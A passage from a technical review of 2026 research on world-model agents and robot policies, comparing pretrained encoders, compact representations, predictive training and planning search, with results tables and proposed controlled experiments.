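In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) present a training method for agents with world models. They consider these agents especially fragile because an unfamiliar image gives a wrong code, and the model then predicts repeatedly from that code, so the error grows with each step.

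1. The algorithm applies small random shifts to all the images in a batch and also blends half of them with unrelated pictures.
2. The encoder turns both halves into codes, and the predictor rolls them forward several steps.
3. One loss term compares each predicted code with the code of the real later frame, shifted but not blended. A blended image must therefore lead to the same prediction as an ordinary one.
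4. Another term pulls the code of a blended frame towards the code of the same frame without blending.

The researchers trained ten agents per task on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of visual change.

| Agent | Six tasks with simple figures | Four robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
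| Best of the eight rival methods | 752 | 92 |

The TD-MPC2 version learned about as fast as the original. Blending every image in the batch gave much lower scores than blending half. On two robot-arm tasks, removing the prediction term reduced the score to 46% of its original value. Rotated cameras were still difficult to handle.

None of the eight competing methods used a pretrained encoder, and Jones and colleagues compared their pretrained encoders with a standard DreamerV3 without pretraining. It is therefore unclear how much of pretraining's advantage would remain against an agent trained from scratch for robustness. The closest evidence comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who found no reliable gain from random colour changes, but these are a much weaker method.

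### New objects, dynamics and goals

Almost all of this evidence concerns new appearance, and the evidence for new objects is mixed. Schneider's and Jones's teams both found that pretraining brought no advantage when agents had practised on many objects and then met unfamiliar ones. Pretraining mattered a great deal when there were few demonstrations. The physical robot that Dasari and colleagues trained without it failed every trial with unfamiliar cups, bowls and other objects. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the goal object, the agents with frozen encoders still succeeded in at least 82% of attempts. The agents with world models did as well, even when their encoders were trained from scratch.

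The pretrained robot policy π0.5, which has 3.3 billion weights, shows how uneven generalisation can be. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* gives its success on a set of simulated tasks after different changes:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Objects | 79% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% |
| Surroundings | 47% |
| Task | 15% |
| Positions of objects | 8% |

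These figures do not isolate the effect of pretraining, since there is no matching policy trained from scratch, but they show that a policy can cope with changed objects and still fail when familiar ones move. Pretraining seems to matter in scenes with random changes. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, a small policy with a pretrained encoder lost only 2.4 points in such scenes, while two policies without a pretrained encoder fell below 2%.

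There is no comparable evidence that visual features help when the physics changes, and little reason to expect it, since a picture of a box doesn't show its weight. The studies of appearance deliberately kept the physics the same, although Schneider and colleagues' changes in body size probably altered how the simulated figures moved. Robot engineers use other methods to handle such changes. He and Xu describe policies trained in simulators with random masses and friction, and a four-legged robot that inferred the physical conditions from its recent states and actions and adapted within a fraction of a second.

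An agent can pursue new goals only if its policy or planner takes the goal as an input. DINO-WM can plan towards new goal images with frozen features, but this ability comes from its world model and search. A policy built for one fixed task on a frozen encoder has no input that indicates when the task has changed.

### An experiment to settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would vary the encoder and the training conditions independently. It could use the paired houses of Srivastava and colleagues, a robot-arm task and a driving task, with one world-model agent, one image size and one reconstruction target throughout. The agent would have one of five encoders: trained from scratch, trained from scratch with the method of Park and colleagues, or pretrained and then frozen, partly fine-tuned or fully fine-tuned. Half the agents would train with the same surface materials throughout, and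 the other half with 80% of a large set of materials. Ten agents per combination would require

$$5 \times 2 \times 3 \times 10 = 300$$

training runs, fewer than half of the 756 that Schneider and colleagues carried out with DreamerV3. The researchers could then test every trained agent on unseen materials, lighting, objects, camera angles, friction and goals, separately and in combination. For the test of new goals, the agents would need to receive the goal as a picture from the start.

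If the kind of change explains the conflict, the from-scratch agents should match or beat the frozen encoders on unseen materials when the materials varied in training, and do clearly worse when the materials did not vary. If the robustly trained from-scratch agents match the frozen encoders even without that variation, engineers can get the benefit without outside images. If they match the frozen encoders only on changes that resemble the blended pictures, pretraining adds something that augmentation can't easily supply. It would be surprising if pretrained encoders had an advantage under changed friction, and this would suggest that they produce better policies in general rather than better perception.

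A second laboratory would have to repeat the experiment. He and Xu graded 185 transfer claims and found no independent replication of any. Only 15 of the claims came from comparisons that isolated the transferred component and reported how much the results varied.

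## Whether small size, prediction or planning does the work

He and Xu's complaint that few studies isolate the component they credit also applies to agents with compact world models. Such an agent usually uses a smaller representation than the agent it is compared with, trains its encoder by prediction and sometimes plans before acting, so any of these could explain better performance. Ha and Schmidhuber's ablation, for example, could not separate the value of prediction from the value of memory. Several studies from 2026 come closer to isolating the cause by changing one part of an agent at a time and keeping most of it the same.

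### Forty-eight tokens or 256

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* tests the effect of small size most directly. Its robot policy, CoRP, has only 48.9 million weights. A DINOv2 encoder turns each camera view into 256 tokens, one per image patch. A resampler then reduces these to 48 tokens, using 48 learned queries that each collect a weighted mixture of the patch tokens. The written instruction adjusts the queries, so "open the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove" can draw different mixtures from the same picture. A small action generator reads the 48 tokens, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and produces a block of actions by flow matching, as LeWAM does.

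The researchers kept the action generator the same throughout and changed what came before it. They tested each version on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 robot-arm tasks in four groups, with 50 attempts per task. As the earlier comparison of its encoders showed, starting from random weights or freezing the pretrained encoder costs CoRP 19 to 20 points. Passing on all 256 tokens cut average success from 97.0% to 83.2%, so on this benchmark the number of tokens appears to matter almost as much as pretraining and fine-tuning. But the gain is very uneven across the four groups:

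| Group of tasks | All 256 tokens | 48 tokens | 48 tokens with a variational bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 89.6% | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Goal | 55.8% | 95.8% | 33.0% |
| Long | 87.6% | 94.4% | 83.6% |
| Average | 83.2% | 97.0% | 75.9% |

Nearly three quarters of the gain from 48 tokens comes from the Goal group, in which all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction identifies the task. Without the instruction, CoRP succeeded in 9.2% of attempts there, about what picking one of the ten tasks at random would give. Swapping in another task's instruction while keeping the picture the same changed the 48 tokens by 49.7% on average and the 256 tokens by only 5.4%. The visual part of the input therefore already reflects the task in the 48-token version, while the small action generator has to work out which patches matter in the 256-token version.

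The comparison changes both the number of tokens and how they are chosen, because the 256-token version has no resampler. Testing a resampler with 256 outputs, guided by the instruction in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer tokens and how much from choosing them well. The swap test suggests that choosing matters a great deal. The smaller input may also have reduced overfitting, since the 48-token version ended training with a higher error on the demonstrations than the other versions in this comparison but succeeded more often.

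CoRP uses few tokens, but each is a long vector of 768 numbers. Its 48 tokens hold 36,864 numbers per view, about a quarter as many as the picture. The 256-token version holds 196,608, more than the picture. A narrower CoRP with 180 numbers per token, or 8,640 per view, averaged 93.9%, and its largest drop was on the long tasks. Token width also sets the size of the action generator, so the drop may not come from the representation.

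Each version had only one training run, with the same random seed. With 2,000 attempts per version, sampling error is at most about one point, but the variation between training runs is unknown. LIBERO also tests a policy on the tasks it trained on, so these results don't measure generalisation to new tasks. Larger models do better on RoboTwin 2.0, where CoRP succeeded in 75.8% of attempts in clean scenes and 73.4% in randomised ones. Motus, a world-action model with 8 billion weights, reached 88.7% and 87.0%, and GigaWorld-Policy, with 11.4 billion, reached 86.4% and 85.0%. Without its video pretraining, Motus scored 77.6% and 77.0%, which is 10 or 11 points lower and only 2 to 4 points above CoRP, despite Motus having about 160 times as many weights.

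### Two kinds of compression

The variational bottleneck in the last column of the table also compresses the representation, but it cut success on the Goal tasks from 95.8% to 33.0%. The resampler limits how many tokens the action generator receives and puts no limit on what each token holds. The bottleneck keeps every token and charges for the information in it. It replaces each number in a token with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both of which depend on the picture, and adds a penalty proportional to

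$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero only if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, in which case the draw carries no information about the picture.

Suppose one number records whether the target is on the left or the right. If the network uses means of −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the action generator can read the number almost without error, but the penalty is 3.8. With means of −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty falls to 0.125, but the sign of the number is wrong 31% of the time. The penalty doesn't depend on the instruction, so it applies equally to details the current task needs, such as the target's position, and details it doesn't, such as the colour of the table.

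The measurements fit this explanation. With the bottleneck, swapping the instruction changed the 48 tokens by only 13.6%, and a classifier identified the right Goal task from those tokens in 69.6% of cases, compared with 100% without the bottleneck. By contrast, when the bottleneck was added to the 256-token version, the classifier identified the right Goal task 99.9% of the time, but the robot completed only 33.6% of attempts. This suggests that the tokens still contained enough information to identify the task but had lost the visual detail needed to carry it out.

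The variational penalty and SIGReg, the regulariser in *LeWorldModel*, both use a standard normal distribution as their target, but they have opposite effects. SIGReg requires the codes of many different pictures to form a Gaussian distribution together, which pushes the codes apart. The variational penalty pulls the distribution for each picture towards the same Gaussian, so if it succeeded completely, every picture would have the same distribution and the representation would collapse.

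The bottleneck result doesn't rule out soft compression in general, because the experiments used only one penalty weight, $4 \times 10^{-8}$. A weaker or differently scheduled penalty might do less harm. Ha and Schmidhuber's autoencoder had the same kind of penalty, and their car-racing agent drove well using its codes.

### Faster planning from the same data

A smaller representation may improve sample efficiency, or it may only reduce the computation needed for each decision. Advocates sometimes cite one as evidence for the other.

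*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind of saving on recordings of real driving. It uses a frozen DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, to produce 1,024 numbers per patch. A small trainable network, the projector, merges neighbouring patches into 16 times fewer, with 256 numbers each, so the representation has 64 times fewer numbers. A world model then predicts the next compressed representation from the last few and the car's movement, and SIGReg prevents the projector from collapsing.

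To plan, the system takes 256 candidate routes from a library, predicts the code each would lead to after four seconds, and picks the route whose code is closest to that of the image the camera actually recorded at that time. A car on the road doesn't have this future image, so this tests the world model, not a complete driving system. The table gives results on 100 test scenes for models trained on the same 10 hours of video. The driving score has a maximum of 100 and includes safety checks.

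| World model | Representation of a frame | Planning time per scene | Driving score | Error in final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | One vector | 0.7 s | 48.3 | 12.4 m |
| DINO-WM | All patches | 91.8 s | 68.3 | 3.9 m |
| JEPA-WM, a later model of the same kind | All patches | 101.0 s | 74.2 | 4.0 m |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 16 times fewer patches | 0.8 s | 76.6 | 4.2 m |

AD-E2E-JEPA planned more than 100 times faster than the two models that use all patches, with a similar driving score and position error. It was faster partly because it uses 16 times fewer tokens, which means 256 times fewer comparisons in a transformer. All three models used the same data, so AD-E2E-JEPA saved computation, not data. The small differences in driving score mean little on 100 scenes. When Zhu and colleagues also trained AD-E2E-JEPA to predict several steps ahead, the position error fell to 3.5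 metres, but the driving score fell to 70.4.

An engineer can use the time saved by a faster model to search more candidate routes. On the full set of 12,146 scenes, a version trained on 70 hours of video scored 67.3 with 256 candidates and 72.9 with 8,192, although the larger search took 18.2 seconds per scene. That gain of 5.6 points was more than twice the 2.4 points gained by training on 70 hours of video instead of 10, which raised the score from 64.9 to 67.3.

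LeWorldModel performed poorly, with an average error of 12.4 metres for goals that were on average about 20 metres away. One vector may be too coarse for a street scene, but LeWorldModel's encoder also learned from scratch on the 10 hours of driving, while the other three models used a frozen encoder pretrained on a very large image collection. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of representation size from the effect of pretraining.

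A further experiment isolates the effect of prediction. Zhu and colleagues removed the predictor, added a network that outputs a route, and trained the whole system to imitate human drivers. The system scored 80.2 when its projector started from random weights and 85.4 when the projector had first been trained as part of the world model. Both projectors have the same shape and number of tokens, so the 5.2-point gain comes from the earlier training rather than small size.

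### Choosing what a compact code keeps

If what a code keeps matters more than how small it is, a small code with badly chosen contents should do poorly. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* with TC-WM, a world model built on frozen DINOv2 features. A linear map compresses these features into a shorter code, and a predictor learns how the code changes after each action. Two further training signals determine what the code keeps. One ties part of it to the robot's joint and gripper readings, and the other requires that a second linear map can rebuild the DINOv2 features from the code.

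TC-WM was tested in nine simulated environments. On mazes and other easy planning tasks, where the best rivals already did well, it only matched them. On three robot-arm tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg), it was the only model that beat DINO-WM on all three. Every model had 200 demonstrations for each of these tasks, so the gain came from making better use of the same amount of data.

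The ablations show that the representation's small size alone did not produce these results. When the researchers replaced the learned projection with a random one, performance was poor. Their version of MuZero, another agent, used the same projection but learned from different signals, and it didn't beat DINO-WM on all three robot-arm tasks. When the model no longer had to reconstruct the features, the code collapsed and planning failed, even though the error in predicting the next code was very low. Removing the robot's own readings left predicted images almost as good as before but lowered the success rate.

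TC-WM's code is also less compact than the name suggests. The model that Fu and colleagues examined most closely uses 256 numbers per patch instead of DINOv2's 384, and keeps the same number of patches. The results support selecting features for control, but they are weak evidence for very small codes.

Reward can also guide which parts of a representation are kept. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from DreamerV3's latent state and multiplies each number in it by a learned weight between 0 and 1. Training lowers a weight unless the number helps to predict the reward or identify the task, and the policy and value function use only what remains. The agent also seeks out experiences that expose hidden properties, for instance by lifting two cubes to learn which is heavier. Feng and colleagues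 report that the policies adapt to new skills, new combinations of objects and unseen tasks with little data. Some of that could be due to the better exploration, which gives the agent more informative data whatever the size of the latent state.

Their definition of a minimal representation includes only the facts that directly determine the reward and the facts that determine those one step earlier. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a room behind a locked door. The reward depends on the robot's position, which depends on whether the door is open, which depends on whether the robot holds the key. The key is two steps removed from the position, so the definition excludes it. Feng and colleagues describe the learned weights as a practical approximation, so the weights need not follow the definition exactly. But a code that keeps only what predicts the immediate reward could drop the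 key, and the agent would then be unable to plan for it.

### Prediction with the size held constant

Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, give the cleanest evidence on prediction in robot policies. Their world-action model learns its encoder together with the policy. One part predicts the robot's actions and another predicts the codes of the next four frames, but the model doesn't search through possible futures. In their controlled experiments, they pretrained a small version from random weights on 245 hours of robot recordings, then trained it further on LIBERO. They tested it on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the background, camera, lighting, objects and other conditions.

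A model trained only to predict actions succeeded in 71.95% of attempts on LIBERO and 2.09% on LIBERO-Plus. Also training it to predict future codes raised these figures to 95.85% and 27.20%. The inputs to the policy and the training budget stayed the same, so neither small size nor planning can explain the gain. Two other objectives from image and video research, filling in hidden parts of a clip and matching different crops of it, generally helped less. The encoder's prediction target therefore matters, and predicting the effects of actions worked best.

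The same study gives a reason not to judge a representation by its effective dimension. Zhao and colleagues compared ways of preventing collapse and measured the effective rank of the resulting codes, the same kind of count that LeWAM reports for LeWorldModel. One method was a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which V-JEPA 2 also uses, and another was VISReg, a relative of SIGReg that pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution. They also tried stopping the error in predicted actions from changing the encoder.

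| Protection against collapse | Can the action error change the encoder? | Effective rank | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1.0 | 2.18% |
| Slow copy | Yes | 76.8 | 30.43% |
| Slow copy and VISReg | Yes | 46.5 | 24.92% |
| Slow copy | No | 69.6 | 16.25% |
| Slow copy and VISReg | No | 63.9 | 25.30% |

An effective rank of 1 marks a failure, but above that, rank is a poor guide to how often the policy succeeds. The two versions with only a slow copy have similar ranks, but one succeeds nearly twice as often as the other. The two versions with VISReg succeed about equally often despite different ranks. With SIGReg alone and the action error shaping the encoder, the rank was 76.8, the same as with the slow copy, but the policy did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that once the encoder learns what matters from the action error, a fixed Gaussian target hinders it.

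A code can have many directions and still fill them with the wrong things. The researchers measured how much of the codes' variance comes from change within a recording:

$$R_{\text{temporal}} = \frac{\text{average variance within a recording}}{\text{total variance}}$$

If the brightness of the room differs between recordings with a variance of 9, and the movement of the arm contributes a variance of 1, movement accounts for 0.1 of the total variance. During pretraining with the slow copy alone, this share fell quickly, so the representation increasingly described features that stay constant within a recording. Fu, Siebert and colleagues had warned of this with LeWorldModel. The usual protections against collapse do not prevent it. To counter this, Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to errors in what changes over the predicted frames and ignored patches in which almost nothing moved. Success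 on LIBERO-Plus rose from 30.43% to 36.90%.

They then trained a version with 1.6 billion weights on about 6,400 hours of recordings, starting the encoder from V-JEPA 2.1 and training it further with the rest of the model. This model did better than versions that used the same predictor and policy with a frozen encoder, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The result agrees with CoRP's finding that a pretrained encoder works best when training on actions can still change it.

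### Prediction without planning

Comparing MR.Q with Newt is one way to study how much planning adds. MR.Q is a model-free agent whose encoder learns partly by predicting the next latent state, the reward and the end of the episode. The agent never uses these predictions to simulate future steps. Newt has a similar predictive objective, but before each action it plans by searching through futures predicted by its world model, as TD-MPC2 does.

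Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent of each type on 200 simulated tasks at once, including walking, handling objects and arcade games. They used 10 million steps in total, compared with 100 million in earlier work on Newt, to see which agent learns faster. They also tested how quickly the trained agents adapted to 28 new tasks. Scores are normalised to put all tasks on the same scale.

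| Test | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, after 2 million steps | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 28 new tasks, before any further training | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 28 new tasks, after 100,000 steps of further training | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 28 new tasks, after 200,000 steps of further training | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q learned faster and transferred better than Newt, and it took less time to train because it did no searching. But the two agents had similar scores by the end of the 200-task run. On the new tasks, MR.Q had the higher average but was ahead on only 17 of the 28. Planning was not necessary for sample efficiency here, but the agents also differ in how their value functions learn, because Newt is based on TD-MPC2 and MR.Q on TD3, a standard model-free algorithm.

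A third agent makes the results harder to interpret. Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed MR.Q's encoder and gave TD3 the raw physical measurements, along with a list of 512 numbers representing the instruction. MR.Q beat this agent in three of four groups of tasks and matched it in the fourth, which is evidence that learning by prediction helps. But the agent without an encoder matched or beat Newt in all four, even though Newt both learns by prediction and plans. The low budget may not suit Newt, whose developers designed it for longer training. The physical measurements also help the agent without an encoder, because it doesn't have to extract them from images. When MR.Q and Newt both used camera images and a frozen DINOv2 encoder, MR.Q won in all five groups of tasks the researchers tried.

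The best evidence in this study that prediction helps is a smaller experiment that keeps the learning algorithm the same. The researchers trained PPO on two simulated bodies, a cheetah and a humanoid, with networks of four sizes. Without prediction, larger networks did hardly better than small ones and sometimes worse. Adding prediction improved PPO at every size. Prediction appears to supply a training signal that large networks need and that reward alone does not provide, which is close to Ha and Schmidhuber's original argument.

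### Why search can make an agent worse

One might expect search to help whenever the world model is accurate. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can fail even with a perfect model. In their example, the agent has to walk along a chain of states to a reward at the end. At every step, one of $A$ actions moves it forward, and all the others send it to a dead end for good. The agent draws $m$ random plans of $n$ steps each and simulates them perfectly. The probability that at least one plan stays on the chain is

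$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

If a planner samples 1,000 plans uniformly at random, with 10 actions available at each step, the probability that it samples a particular plan is 0.63 for plans of three steps and about $10^{-7}$ for plans of ten. An agent with an accurate value function could reach the reward by taking the highest-value action at each step. Practical planners draw some of their plans from a learned policy, which helps, but most still look only about three steps ahead and rely on a value function beyond that.

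Chang and colleagues then added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q. Search made MR.Q worse on most tasks, but it improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all of the simulated figures from the same benchmark. The accuracy of the models doesn't explain the difference. On the task of making a two-legged figure run, the two agents predicted the value of a plan almost equally well, with errors of 12.5 and 12.2, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 263 points out of 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 158.

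The cause is the value function, which learns to predict the outcome of the actions that the policy network would choose, while the agent acts on the choices of the search. The value function therefore has to estimate values in situations where it has little relevant data, and it tends to overestimate them. Search makes this worse because it selects the plan with the highest estimate. The value function could be trained on the search's choices instead, but that would require a full search for every training example.

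Chang and colleagues instead trained ten value functions and used the lowest of their ten estimates. Suppose the estimates range from 48 to 52 for a familiar action and from 30 to 70 for an unfamiliar one. An agent that relies on a single estimate may choose the unfamiliar action because that estimate happens to be 70. An agent that uses the lowest estimate chooses the familiar action, because 48 is higher than 30. They called their agent MRS.Q and tested it on more than 50 tasks, with ten training runs per task.

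| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q: search and ten value functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (walking and running bodies) | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control (simulated figures) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

With the correction, search nearly doubled MR.Q's score on the humanoid robot with hands, which has the most joints to control. On the DeepMind tasks, MR.Q without search still did slightly better. So planning can help an agent that has learned its representation by prediction, at least for complicated bodies. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from search itself, because MRS.Q also has ten value functions where MR.Q has two, and the ablations in the main comparison all use search. Testing an agent with ten value functions and no search would separate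 the effect of search from that of the extra value functions.

Scott Fujimoto helped create MR.Q and worked on both studies of it. The two studies found that a predictive encoder is valuable without planning, but independent groups should repeat the comparison. *LeWAM* gives some outside support, since its policy did nearly as well without planning as with it.

### Many directions in few tokens

Obando-Ceron and colleagues also measured the effective dimension of the representations, defined as the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance. On two groups of tasks, it was 89 and 66 for MR.Q, compared with 21 and 15 for the agent without an encoder. They conclude that prediction prevents the representation from collapsing into a few directions. This seems to contradict the results for CoRP, which performed better with a smaller representation.

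The two results concern different quantities, so they can both be true. The table lists what changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Vector length | Number of tokens | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRP against its 256-token version | 768 numbers per token in both | 48 against 256 per view | |
| AD-E2E-JEPA against JEPA-WM | 256 against 1,024 numbers per patch | 16 times fewer | |
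| TC-WM against DINO-WM | 256 against about 384 numbers per patch | The same | Fuller use of the available numbers |
| MR.Q against the agent without an encoder | 512 numbers against 512 plus the physical measurements | One vector each | 89 against 21, and 66 against 15 |

CoRP reduced the number of tokens, while MR.Q raised the effective dimension of a single vector whose length hardly changed. A representation can have both few tokens and a high effective dimension. Many of a picture's 256 patches may show the same stretch of empty table, so their tokens are nearly identical. Removing the duplicates leaves far fewer numbers but almost as many independent directions. A code of 48 tokens contains 36,864 numbers, so it could still use thousands of directions.

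MR.Q's figures also don't simply show that a higher dimension is better. The agent that produced the low figures has no encoder, so a collapsed encoder can't explain them. Its input is the physical measurements joined to 512 numbers that represent the instruction. One group has 12 tasks, each with its own instruction, and the lists of numbers for 12 instructions can vary in at most 11 directions. The other group has six tasks, so its lists can vary in at most five. If the researchers measured this input directly, as their description suggests, much of the low dimension reflects how few instructions there were.

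MR.Q can also have a high effective dimension without having learned more facts about the world, because its training favours features from which an almost linear formula can compute the value of an action, and such features often need extra directions. Suppose a robot's position $x$ runs from −1 to 1 and its value is $1 - x^2$, which is highest in the middle. No linear formula in $x$ alone gives this value, but one that uses both $x$ and $x^2$ does. If positions are spread evenly over the range, the two features are uncorrelated and $x$ holds 79% of their combined variance, so reaching 95% takes two directions although only one quantity varies. An encoder can therefore raise the effective dimension by representing the same information in a more convenient form, just as the pendulum's angle took up more than one direction despite being a single quantity.

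The measurements don't show whether the extra directions cause MR.Q's better scores or merely accompany them. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that what the directions encode matters more than how many there are. Todorov and Sabatelli's agent for ten robot-arm tasks did slightly better with 24 numbers than with no limit, which also suggests that an agent may use more directions than it needs. Putting their fixed projection into MR.Q would be a simple way to test this. If MR.Q kept its lead with only 20 numbers, the 89 directions would be a by-product of training by prediction; otherwise, they would be part of the cause. Showing how prediction affects the effective dimension would also require running an agent with the same encoder as MR.Q but without the predictive training.

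The larger experiment that is missing would vary size, prediction and planning in one agent and repeat everything with different amounts of data. A version of MR.Q that learns from camera images would suit it, because an engineer can switch its prediction and its search on and off. A resampler of CoRP's kind would pass on 1, 16, 48 or 256 tokens, with the instruction guiding the choice each time. All agents would have ten value functions, and each would train with a tenth, a third or all of the interaction budget. Five training runs per combination would require

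$$4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 5 = 240$$

runs. If small size improves sample efficiency, the agents with few tokens should gain the most over the 256-token agents when data are scarcest. If it saves only computing, the agents should reach the same score from the same amount of interaction, and the small ones should simply get there sooner. Planning could complicate this second outcome, because an agent with fewer tokens can try more plans in the time available. The researchers would therefore have to compare the planning agents twice, once with the same number of plans and once with the same time per decision.
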